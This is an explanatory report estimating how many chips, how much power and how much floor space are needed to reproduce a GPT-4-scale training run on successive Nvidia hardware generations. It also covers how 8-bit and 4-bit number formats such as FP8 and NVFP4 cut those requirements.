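# How Small a Facility Can Train an AI Model of Fixed Capability

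## What does it mean for a training facility to shrink while AI data centres grow?

Companies build large AI models in data centres, which hold thousands of specialised chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest of these sites have grown quickly. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the nonprofit AI research institute Epoch AI prepared for the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), estimates that the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model at its release in March 2023, drew about 22 megawatts (MW). In November 2026, the largest site was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 MW, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

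Over the same years, the facility needed to train another model as good as GPT-4 has been getting smaller, because newer chips do more arithmetic per second and per watt, and newer training methods reach the same result with less arithmetic. A developer who only wants to match a 2023 model can therefore use a smaller building, while developers competing for the best model still build bigger ones. The minimum size matters to governments because regulators who watch only the largest clusters will miss a capability once an ordinary cluster can produce it.

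### Compute, speed and time

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, the developer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a short word or a piece of one), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. This work consists of adding and multiplying decimal numbers, and each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. People often write "FLOPS" for both, although the first is an amount and the second is a rate.

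The chips that do this work are accelerators, most often graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. Nvidia's A100, which was used to train GPT-4, has a peak speed of about 3.1×10^14 FLOP/s, so a single A100 would need roughly two thousand years for a run of GPT-4's size. Developers therefore link thousands of chips into a cluster and divide the work. Patel and Nishball (2024), of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describe the usual division in *100,000 H100 Clusters*. The eight chips in one server share the arithmetic of each layer of the model, successive servers handle successive layers, and separate groups of servers process different batches of text and then pool their adjustments to the model. The chips inside a server have to exchange data almost constantly, while the separate groups exchange much less.

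A training run usually takes place at a single site because fast links are cheap only over short distances. Optical transceivers that reach about 50 metres are inexpensive, but those that reach between 500 metres and 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much, and those for longer distances cost at least ten times as much.

No cluster runs at its peak speed. Chips wait for data from other chips, servers fail, and the run restarts from a saved copy. The share of peak speed that a run really achieves is its utilisation, which EPRI puts at 30–40% for most large runs, with no clear trend over time. The number of chips then follows from one line of arithmetic:

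**chips = training compute / (peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds)**

Halve the training compute and the chip count halves. A doubling of chip speed, utilisation or running time does the same.

A second line turns chips into electricity:

**facility power = chips × power per chip, with its share of server and network × cooling overhead**

The middle term is much larger than the figure on the chip's specification sheet. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, is rated at 700 watts, but EPRI puts it at about 1,500 watts in a large cluster, including its share of processors, fans, switches and other equipment. The last term, which engineers call power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of the power the whole site consumes to the power the computing equipment consumes. It averages 1.1 at Google and is below 1.3 at most very large operators. Leaving it out gives "IT power", the measure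 used for the New Carlisle figure. The 22 MW for GPT-4 includes cooling, so the gap between the two sites is a little wider than the difference between their figures. Both figures are capacities. A site needs enough transformers and cooling for its peak, though EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw about 70% of their rated power on average.

### The GPT-4 baseline

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's hardware, training compute or size in its technical report, so every number that follows is an outside estimate. Most of them trace back to SemiAnalysis. Patel and Wong (2023) drew on many unnamed sources for *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. A summary that circulated afterwards, *GPT-4 Tokens*, gives the training figures as about 2.15×10^25 FLOP on about 25,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days, at 32–36% utilisation. According to the summary, a very large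 number of failures and restarts caused part of the low utilisation.

These figures are consistent with each other. At peak speed, 25,000 A100s would perform about 6.1×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and 2.15×10^25 is 35% of that, or 32% of the total for 100 days. This is only weak evidence that the figures are accurate, since whoever compiled the list may well have calculated the utilisation from the other three numbers.

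A year later, Patel and Nishball of the same firm kept the compute and duration but put the cluster at about 20,000 A100s, which would require a utilisation of 40–44%. That is high for a run with so many failures and above the range EPRI reports for large runs generally, so 25,000 looks like the better guess. Epoch AI estimates the compute at 2.1×10^25 FLOP and marks the figure "low-precision". It derived the figure from the training hardware and training time, so the estimate probably relies on the same reports and is not independent confirmation.

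Rounding these estimates gives a convenient yardstick, the reference run: 2×10^25 FLOP completed in 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. At a utilisation of one third, the formula gives

2×10^25 / (3.1×10^14 × 0.33 × 7.8×10^6) ≈ 25,000 A100s.

Utilisation matters a good deal here. At 40% the answer falls to about 20,600 chips, and at 30% it rises to about 27,500.

An A100 is rated at 400 watts. Doubling that to cover the server and network gives 800 watts per chip, or 20 MW for the cluster, and multiplying by 1.1 for cooling brings the facility to 22 MW, the same as EPRI's figure. Epoch AI uses a cruder rule elsewhere, multiplying the power of the chips by 2.5 to cover everything else on the site, which gives 25 MW. With the lower count of 20,000 chips, the two methods give 18 and 20 MW. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of about 20 MW.

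*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cluster's hardware cost about $800 million to buy. It attributes only about $40 million, including electricity, to the GPT-4 run itself, because the machines kept most of their value afterwards. Someone who wants to repeat the run still has to buy or rent the whole cluster.

The reference run covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Developers also use compute on earlier experiments, failed attempts and tests, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. Total compute can rise even when the final run shrinks. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5 but probably used more compute overall, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion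 in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A developer copying known methods can presumably skip many of the experiments, so the low end of the range is a better estimate for it than for the developer that worked those methods out.

### What counts as the same capability

The size of the facility needed to train a model "as good as GPT-4" depends on how "as good" is measured. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish a model's performance, a metric such as its error on a test set, from its capabilities, the kinds of problem it can solve. Capabilities do not improve evenly with performance. Language models have learned three-digit addition rather suddenly after small increases in compute. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and improvements since then have had almost no practical value.

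The simplest measure for a language model is its loss, the size of its errors when it predicts text. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, so researchers can work out how much compute a new method saves over an old one. Matthew Barnett, in an essay for Epoch AI, cites a best estimate on this basis that the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance has shrunk by a factor of about three each year. He adds that the fall would be faster if the estimate included post-training. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training covers the later stages that teach it to follow instructions or reason through a problem. Those later stages can make a model far better at mathematics while barely changing its text prediction, so a measure based on loss does not capture the improvement.

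Benchmark scores come closer to what people care about. A benchmark is a fixed exam, so "fixed capability" means a fixed mark on it. Pilz and colleagues found that reaching 93% accuracy on ImageNet, an image recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But developers can train towards a known exam, and strong models soon bunch together near full marks. Models with equal scores can also differ greatly in training compute. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose compute it already knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model that used 1.0×10^24 FLOP, it estimated 4.6×10^24. Facility size is proportional to compute, so an overestimate by a factor of 2.2 would make a 10 MW site look like a 22 MW one.

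A composite index combines many benchmarks, so training towards any one of them changes the total less. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for instance, includes benchmarks across a wide range of difficulties. But two models with the same total can have different strengths. A small recent model might match GPT-4 overall while being much stronger at mathematics and weaker at recalling obscure facts, so anyone worried about one particular ability would do better to test it directly.

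Small differences in the assumed yearly rate lead to large differences in the estimated size of the facility. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, a training run that needed the 22 MW site would need only 0.8 MW three years later, even without better chips. If it falls fourfold a year, the run would need about 0.3 MW. A "GPT-4-class" model here means one that scores about as well as the original GPT-4 of March 2023 on a stated benchmark or index, so the estimate is only as reliable as that measure.

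### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to explain why cheaper methods do not make the big sites shrink too. Better chips and algorithms shift the whole curve of model performance against spending on training compute. A given performance then costs less, so more organisations can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

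If a capability appears only above a certain level of performance, the leading company reaches it first because it spends the most. As training becomes more efficient, a mid-sized firm reaches it, and later an academic group or an individual does, but by then the leader has moved on to something more advanced. For example, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing to train, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to many smaller groups the "critical period", which is the time society has to prepare.

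The model assumes that everyone's budget stays constant and that everyone gets the same improvements. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, so the model understates their advantage. It also assumes that developers have only the AI models they train themselves, which understates what the others can do. Once a company publishes an AI model's parameters, others have its capabilities without needing a training facility.

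The model's horizontal axis is money, so the model needs an adjustment before it can be applied to buildings. When chip prices fall, more organisations can afford a cluster, but the cluster still has the same number of racks. Only the terms in the two formulas affect a facility's size, so the access effect, measured in dollars, and the shrinkage, measured in megawatts, can happen at different rates.

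The same formulas describe the growth of the largest sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, finds that the speed of the leading clusters doubled every nine months, with 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip 1.6 times as fast. A developer repeating the reference run benefits only from the faster chips, and needs about 38% fewer of them each year. Since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record for power has doubled every ten. Those rates are about 3.3 times and 2.3 times a year, which implies that computing per watt improved by about 40% annually. For a run of fixed size and length, that improvement alone cuts the power requirement by nearly 30% a year.

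The gap in size between the two kinds of facility is already very large. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs every month. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Memphis, has since reached a capacity equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, roughly three times the Atlanta site's capacity when Lee made the calculation.

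The formulas don't require large sites to keep growing, and the two effects need not be equally strong. Barnett points out that distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mostly produces an access effect. It makes existing abilities easier to copy but does little for the leading developer. Changes to a model's architecture, such as those in DeepSeek's V3, help at every scale and so give the leaders a reason to spend more. As evidence that efficiency goes with growth, he notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while the compute needed for a given result fell. He adds that the pattern would break if the market filled up, as happened with computers. Their share of the US economy rose until about 2000 and then fell, even though the machines kept improving. If better AI models came to be worth little more than existing ones, the leaders too would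 use their efficiency gains to train in smaller facilities.

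## How many chips, megawatts and square metres does one run need on each generation of hardware?

With the training compute and run length fixed, only the hardware varies. At a utilisation of one third, the reference run needs a cluster with a peak speed of about 7.7×10^18 FLOP/s. The number of chips required is this figure divided by the peak speed of one chip.

Nvidia's A100 (2020) belongs to the Ampere generation and its H100 (2022) to Hopper. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Nvidia began selling whole racks with the Blackwell generation in 2024. The GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack in which 72 accelerators share one fast network, compared with eight in the usual H100 server. The GB300 NVL72 of 2025 and the Vera Rubin NVL72, which started shipping in 2026, have the same layout with improved chips.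 Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two accelerators and a general-purpose processor, but engineers often use the name for a single accelerator, as in the counts below.

### Peak speeds

Published speeds for the same chip can differ by a factor of four. *NVIDIA Blackwell architecture for AI factory* (Wright, 2024) lists 4,000×10^12 FLOP/s for Hopper, while ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* gives about 2,000×10^12. In plain 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 peaks at about 990×10^12. Part of the gap comes from the number format, since a chip can do more operations per second on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. The rest comes from sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero. Sparse figures assume that half the numbers are zeros, which doubles the listed speed, but ordinary training rarely meets this condition. The speed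 without this assumption is called the dense speed.

The same problem affects comparisons between generations. Wright's slide shows a 32-fold rise in speed from Ampere to Blackwell, but it compares 16-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the newer one. With 16-bit arithmetic on both, the rise is eightfold. The table uses dense speeds throughout.

| Chip | Peak speed, 16-bit (10^15 FLOP/s) | Peak speed, 8-bit (10^15 FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Power per chip, with server and network (W) | Racks for the reference run, 16-bit / 8-bit |
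|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.31 | none | 80 | 800 | 780 / – |
| H100, H800 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 80 | 1,500 | 244 / 122 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 5 | 186 | 1,800 | 43 / 22 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 5 | 288 | 2,100 | 43 / 22 |
| Vera Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 288 | 2,900–3,500 | 27 / 7 |

The rack counts assume one-third utilisation, with 32 chips per rack for the A100 and H100 and 72 for the rest. They leave out racks for storage and network switches.

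In 16-bit arithmetic, the reference run needs about 25,000 A100s, 7,800 H100s, 3,100 GB200s or GB300s, or 1,900 Rubin chips. In 8-bit arithmetic, it needs about 3,900 H100s, 1,500 GB200s or GB300s, or 440 Rubin chips. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 on 8-bit numbers but only 1.6 times as fast on 16-bit ones, so a developer who can't train in the shorter formats gains much less from buying it.

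### Nvidia's claims

When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, introduced Blackwell in March 2024, he said that training a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters in 90 days would take 8,000 Hopper chips and 15 MW, or 2,000 Blackwell chips and 4 MW (Data Center Knowledge, 2024). The task is close to the reference run, since Patel and Wong had reported the same parameter count for GPT-4.

Huang's figures can also be checked. *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog* (Smith and Bonshor, 2024) records his remark that a chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take 30 billion seconds to train the model, which implies 3×10^25 FLOP, or 1.5 times the reference run. Over 90 days, that requires 0.48×10^15 FLOP/s from each of 8,000 Hopper chips, or 1.9×10^15 FLOP/s from each of 2,000 Blackwell chips. The Blackwell figure is 77% of the chip's 16-bit peak, far above the utilisation that large runs reach, but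 only 39% of its 8-bit peak. So the claim makes sense only if the Blackwell cluster trains in 8-bit or lower-precision arithmetic.

The Hopper baseline looks slow, at an implied 24% of the H100's 8-bit peak. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) reported 43% for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on clusters of up to 2,304 H100s. At 43%, about 4,500 H100s would finish Huang's run, and Blackwell's advantage would shrink from four times to a little over two. The comparison is imperfect because Huang's example was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token and is harder to run efficiently because the chips must exchange a lot of data. Hopper's software also improved after the keynote. On a model the size of GPT-3, Patel and Nishball found that 8-bit utilisation on the same chips rose from 29.5% in January 2024 to 39.5%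 that December.

Nvidia repeats the fourfold speed-up for a 1.8-trillion-parameter model on its GB200 product page, but for clusters of about 32,768 chips, and labels the figure a projection. It also advertises inference 30 times as fast and energy efficiency 25 times as high. Both figures are for inference, the work of running a finished model, so they don't help estimate the size of a training site.

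Nvidia projects that a Rubin cluster would need a quarter as many chips as a GB200 cluster to train a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 100 trillion tokens in one month. Peak speed accounts for a factor of 3.5 at most, so the rest has to come from higher utilisation. That is plausible for such a large model, because Rubin's links within a rack are twice as fast as the GB200's and each chip has about 50% more memory. A model of GPT-4's size would put less strain on both and might benefit less.

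### Speeds on a shared benchmark

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf Training, a set of standard tests in which companies time how long their systems take to train a given model to a given quality. In the 2025 rounds, according to Nvidia, the GB200 completed the Llama 3.1 405B test up to 3.2 times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips, and the GB300 up to 4.2 times as fast. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic accounted for a speedup of up to 1.4 times on the GB200. Without that switch, the GB200 would have been about 2.3 times as fast as Hopper, close to the 2.5 expected from the chips' peak speeds but well short of the projected four.

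The next round, in June 2026, added a test on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Nvidia reported times of 2.02 minutes for that model on 8,192 GB300s and 7.07 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GB200s. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, Nvidia said the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. The two chips have the same peak speed in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but the GB300 is faster in 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia attributes the GB300's advantage to its larger power budget and its larger memory, which lets each chip hold more of the model and spend less time waiting for data from other chips.

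MLPerf covers only a fragment of a training run, so a time of two minutes doesn't mean that anyone can train DeepSeek-V3 in two minutes. The Llama 3.1 405B test, for example, starts from a model that Meta has already trained and ends when its error on a set of texts falls to a target. The cloud company CoreWeave needed 5.54 minutes for the DeepSeek-V3 test on 2,048 GB300s. Even at the fastest speed that Nvidia reports for the chip, that is about 10^21 FLOP, or one part in 18,000 of the reference run.

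Training settings can also affect the time more than the hardware does. Hewlett Packard Enterprise ran Llama 3.1 405B on a single GB300 rack in a division of the contest where competitors can change the training recipe. It cut the time from 475 minutes to 50 by shortening the warm-up, the early phase in which adjustments to the model are kept small, and by processing less text between adjustments. The ratios between chips are more reliable than the absolute times because the main division holds the recipe nearly constant.

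CoreWeave describes its scaling as near-linear, but going from 2,048 chips to 8,192 made the DeepSeek-V3 test only 2.7 times as fast, so the larger cluster used 46% more chip time for the same work. Smaller clusters lose less time to communication, which slightly favours a developer who wants a small site.

With its June 2026 software, Nvidia measured 1.65×10^15 FLOP/s per GB300 on DeepSeek-V3, up from 1.30×10^15 three months earlier on the same chips. That is one third of the 8-bit peak, the share assumed in the table, and 85% of the speed Blackwell would need to meet Huang's claim of two years earlier. At that rate, about 1,560 GB300s, or 22 racks, would complete the reference run in 90 days. If the GB200 is slower by the full factor of 1.6, the run would take about 2,500 of them, so the table's count of 22 racks for the GB200 in 8-bit arithmetic is probably too low.

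A real run would be slower than the benchmark. Patel and Nishball measured H100s at 54% of their 16-bit peak on Llama 3 405B, but Meta got 41% when it trained the model on about 16,000 H100s. If the GB300 loses speed in the same proportion, the reference run needs about 2,050 chips, or 29 racks.

Hardware failures could increase these requirements. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72. The copper connections between its 72 chips were still unreliable after long testing, and operators lacked good tools for finding faults. A fault in those shared connections can disrupt up to 72 chips, compared with eight in an H100 server. Patel and Nishball expected the problems to ease by the end of that year. By June 2026 several cloud companies had submitted results from 8,192 Blackwell chips working together, but those runs lasted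 only a few minutes, so they are weak evidence of reliability over three months. For Rubin, Nvidia has redesigned the rack so that technicians can replace a switch while the chips keep working.

The cost of the run falls less than the number of chips does. Patel and Nishball put the total cost of owning a GB200, including power and the rest of the cluster, at about 1.6 times that of an H100. A chip that is 3.2 times as fast therefore does about twice as much training per dollar.

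### Megawatts

The power a run needs falls more slowly than the number of chips because each new chip draws more. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts, the H100 at 700, the GB200 at 1,200 and the GB300 at about 1,400. Blackwell gains much of its speed by joining two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a Hopper chip, into one accelerator. It does 2.5 times as much arithmetic as Hopper but draws 1.7 times the power, so at the chip level it does only about 50% more arithmetic per watt.

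Within a generation, too, faster chips draw more power. The British benchmarking firm KRAI compared two Hopper chips for the June 2026 MLPerf round. One drew about 700 watts during training, while the other drew about 510 and took 30–35% longer. KRAI concluded that the difference in power explained most of the difference in speed.

The chip's rating is only part of the load. According to Sun, a GB200 module, which has two accelerators and a processor, can draw up to 2,700 watts, or 1,350 per accelerator. The *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* puts the whole rack at about 120 kilowatts, or 1,670 watts per accelerator including switches and other equipment. Allowing another tenth for storage and the network between racks gives about 1,800 watts. For the GB300, adding its extra 200 watts per chip before that allowance gives about 2,100 watts.

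Rubin's power draw is less certain. Nvidia publishes no figure for the rack, as the cloud provider Spheron points out, and the widely repeated estimates of 190 and 230 kilowatts both come from a single analyst. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, plans cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD* reports a chip rating of 2,300 watts, up from 1,800, though Nvidia has not published that figure either. The table's range of 2,900–3,500 watts per chip assumes racks of 190 and 227 kilowatts, plus the same 10%.

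Nvidia's own planning figure is lower, at 2,500 watts per chip with everything included, or 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100 MW site. It probably assumes that operators run the chips below full power, which Nvidia recommends and says can fit up to 30% more chips into the same power supply. But Nvidia calculates the site's computing speed by multiplying 40,000 by the peak speed of one chip. The site would presumably not reach that speed, since chips run more slowly on less power.

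The facility power below includes the same factor of 1.1 for cooling as the GPT-4 estimate, and the last column uses 200 square metres per megawatt.

| Chip and format | Chips | Facility power (MW) | Building (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 25,000 | 22 | 4,400 |
| H100, 16-bit | 7,800 | 13 | 2,600 |
| H100, 8-bit | 3,900 | 6.4 | 1,300 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 3,100 | 6.2 | 1,200 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 1,500 | 3.1 | 600 |
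| GB300, 8-bit | 1,500 | 3.5 | 700 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1,900 | 6.2–7.4 | 1,200–1,500 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 440 | 1.4–1.7 | 300 |

From the A100 to the GB200, with 16-bit arithmetic on both, the number of chips needed falls eightfold and the power falls 3.5-fold. The two chips are four years apart, so computing per watt grew by about 37% a year, close to the 40% that records at the largest sites imply. Rubin saves no further power in 16-bit arithmetic, because it is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 but draws 1.6 to 1.9 times as much power. In 8-bit arithmetic it roughly halves the power needed. The GB300 rows understate that chip's performance because they are based on peak speeds, and its advantage over the GB200 is mostly in utilisation.

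Energy measurements provide a check on the H100 rows. Patel and Nishball estimate that training Llama 3 405B on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic uses 8.8 joules per token, including cooling. Each token takes about six FLOP per parameter, or 2.4×10^12, so the whole site uses about 3.6 joules per 10^12 FLOP. The H100s in that test ran at 54% of their peak speed, so each accounted for about 1,900 watts. Huang's figure of 15 MW for 8,000 chips implies about the same. The method in the table gives 1,650 watts. Most of the difference is probably due to cooling, because Patel and Nishball assumed a typical rented data centre rather than one as efficient as Google's. In such a building, 7,800 H100s would need 15 MW instead of 13.

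### Racks and square metres

The space the computers occupy has shrunk fastest. Going from the A100 to the GB200 in 16-bit arithmetic reduces the number of racks 18-fold, from about 780 to 43. Faster chips account for a factor of 8, and packing 72 chips into a rack instead of 32 accounts for the other factor of 2.25.

Heat used to prevent such dense packing. Many air-cooled eight-chip servers are eight rack units high, so a standard 42-unit rack has room for five, but operators often install four or fewer because air can't remove the heat of more. Liquid carries heat away much better. The manufacturer MiTAC fits eight AMD accelerators into a liquid-cooled server four units high, so high density doesn't require Nvidia's rack.

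Packing chips closely also saves some power. Over distances of a metre or two, copper cables can link the chips without optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Smith and Bonshor reported Huang as saying that using copper saved 20 kilowatts in each GB200 rack, or about a sixth of what the rack draws. Nvidia's newest racks also accept cooling water at 45°C, which outdoor air can cool in many climates without chillers.

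A rack and its share of the aisles take up perhaps three square metres. On that assumption the A100 cluster would fill about 2,300 square metres of computer room, the GB200 cluster about 130, and seven Rubin racks about 20. Some operators leave empty floor between GB200 racks, because air still cools part of the equipment, so the GB200 figure could easily double. A GB200 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and a Rubin rack about 1.8, each on less than a square metre, and an ordinary office floor would need reinforcement to carry either.

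The whole building shrinks more slowly than the computer room, since transformers, pumps and cooling equipment take up space in proportion to power. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits in roughly 2,000 square metres, which gives the table's figure of 200 square metres per megawatt. Their estimate allows only 1,000 watts per chip. At EPRI's figure of 1,650 watts, which includes cooling, a 10 MW site would hold about 6,000 H100s. With GB200s, it could hold about 5,000 accelerators, equal to 12,500 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Power is therefore a better basis than H100-equivalents for estimating floor area.

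Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that 100 H100-equivalents, drawing about 0.1 MW, fit in a 12-metre container. The container covers about 30 square metres, so it takes 50% more space per megawatt than the larger site. One GB200 rack does as much 16-bit arithmetic as 180 H100s, but it draws 0.12 MW, too much for the container's cooling. Going by power alone, the reference run would need the electricity and cooling of 14 to 17 containers on Rubin chips in 8-bit arithmetic, and of 220 containers on A100s.

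## How much do 8-bit and 4-bit number formats add?

Training in 8-bit arithmetic achieves its potential savings in chips and power only if the model turns out about as good as one trained with longer numbers and the rest of the system can keep up with the faster arithmetic.

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and the rest, called the mantissa, hold the significant digits. For a fixed total, adding exponent bits widens the range but leaves fewer mantissa bits, which makes the steps between numbers coarser. BF16 has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits, FP16 has five and ten, and the FP8 format most relevant here has four and three. The usual 4-bit format, FP4, has two and one, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus their negatives. For numbers within range, rounding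 changes a value by up to 0.4% in BF16, about 6% in this FP8 format, and 20% in FP4.

Chips compute faster with shorter numbers because they feed their arithmetic units a roughly fixed number of bits per cycle, and because circuits that multiply shorter numbers take up less silicon. But a chip needs circuits built for the format, which the A100 lacks for FP8 and Hopper chips lack for FP4. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the GB200 multiplies matrices twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and four times as fast in FP4. On the GB300, FP4 is six times as fast as BF16, so the doubling of speed with each halving of number length is partly a design choice.

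Shorter numbers also take up less memory and take less time to send between chips. Reduced precision halves communication volume, according to Nvidia's guide to its training software, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). If only the arithmetic sped up, chips would spend more of their time waiting for data.

### FP8 training in DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the first FP8 training run on a very large model. Most of the computation in such a model happens in linear layers, which multiply a matrix of weights (the model's parameters) by a matrix of activations (the intermediate results for the text being processed). DeepSeek used FP8 for all three matrix multiplications that training requires in each linear layer: computing the output, passing the error back to earlier layers, and working out how to adjust the weights.

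It kept BF16 or FP32 for the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back, for normalisation, for attention (the step that relates each token to the others), and for the component that chooses which experts handle each token. It also kept the master copy of the weights in FP32, because each adjustment is tiny compared with the weight and a short format would round the adjustment away.

Before converting a group of numbers to FP8, the software rescales them so that the largest one is near the format's maximum value. If a single scaling factor covered a whole matrix, one extreme value would push the others towards zero. DeepSeek therefore used a separate factor for every 128 activations and for every 128×128 block of weights. The size and shape of these groups can affect whether training works. When DeepSeek also used 128×128 blocks for the errors passed back through the network, the loss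 of a 16-billion-parameter test model shot up instead of falling in a run of about 300 billion tokens.

The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision while adding up the products of an 8-bit multiplication, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek's software worked around this by moving partial sums into FP32 registers after every 128 products, but the extra movement slowed the chip somewhat. Blackwell chips avoid much of this slowdown because they apply the scaling factors in hardware.

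To measure how much FP8 degrades training, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16, one with 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with about 230 billion on 0.9 trillion. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training. Each test used less than a tenth of the 14.8 trillion tokens in the full run, and DeepSeek did not train a BF16 version of the full model for comparison. The full run finished without any rollbacks.

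In a mixture-of-experts model, activations travel to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and the results travel back. DeepSeek sent the activations in FP8 but kept the results in BF16, which cut this communication by about a quarter. Using FP8 in both directions would have cut it by half.

### 4-bit training with NVFP4

NVFP4 is Nvidia's 4-bit format. Every 16 neighbouring numbers share an 8-bit scaling factor, and a 32-bit factor applies to the whole matrix. Counting the 8-bit factor, each number takes 4.5 bits. In the older MXFP4 format, 32 numbers share one factor, which must be a power of two.

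Suppose the largest number in a block is 3.1. Dividing it by about 0.52 would map it to 6, the top of the range. MXFP4 cannot store 0.52 as a scale factor, so the software rounds the factor up to 1. The 3.1 is then stored as 3, and the values 4 and 6 go unused. NVFP4 can store a factor close to 0.52, so it uses the full range. When Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both formats, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss.

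Even with better scaling, Nvidia needed other measures. It kept about 15% of the linear layers in higher precision, most of them at the end of the network, because training diverged when every linear layer used FP4. It scaled weights in 16×16 blocks so that the forward and backward passes would use the same rounded weights. It applied a random Hadamard transform, which mixes small groups of numbers so that one extreme value spreads across its group. The transform is applied to both of the matrices being multiplied, so it cancels out of their product.

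The fourth measure was stochastic rounding of the gradients, the numbers that determine each adjustment. A value of 2.25 has a 75% chance of becoming 2 and a 25% chance of becoming 3, so the errors average out.

Nvidia tested the recipe by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in FP8. On coding tests it averaged 56.7 against 59.5, a gap Nvidia suspects is noise. Its loss was less than 1% above the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% above it at the end.

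After testing NVFP4, Nvidia used it to train a released model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on 25 trillion tokens. The model has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. By the end of training, 7% of the weight gradients were exactly zero. In a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16, probably because it rounds very small gradients to zero. The extra zeros disappeared when Nvidia switched the smaller model back to BF16.

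*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active, and trained on 20 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 6.6×10^24 FLOP, a third of the reference run. Nvidia says that, to its knowledge, this is the largest demonstration of stable NVFP4 training so far. Three times during the run, Nvidia copied the model and trained the copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. On average, the NVFP4 loss was less than 0.4% higher than the BF16 loss.

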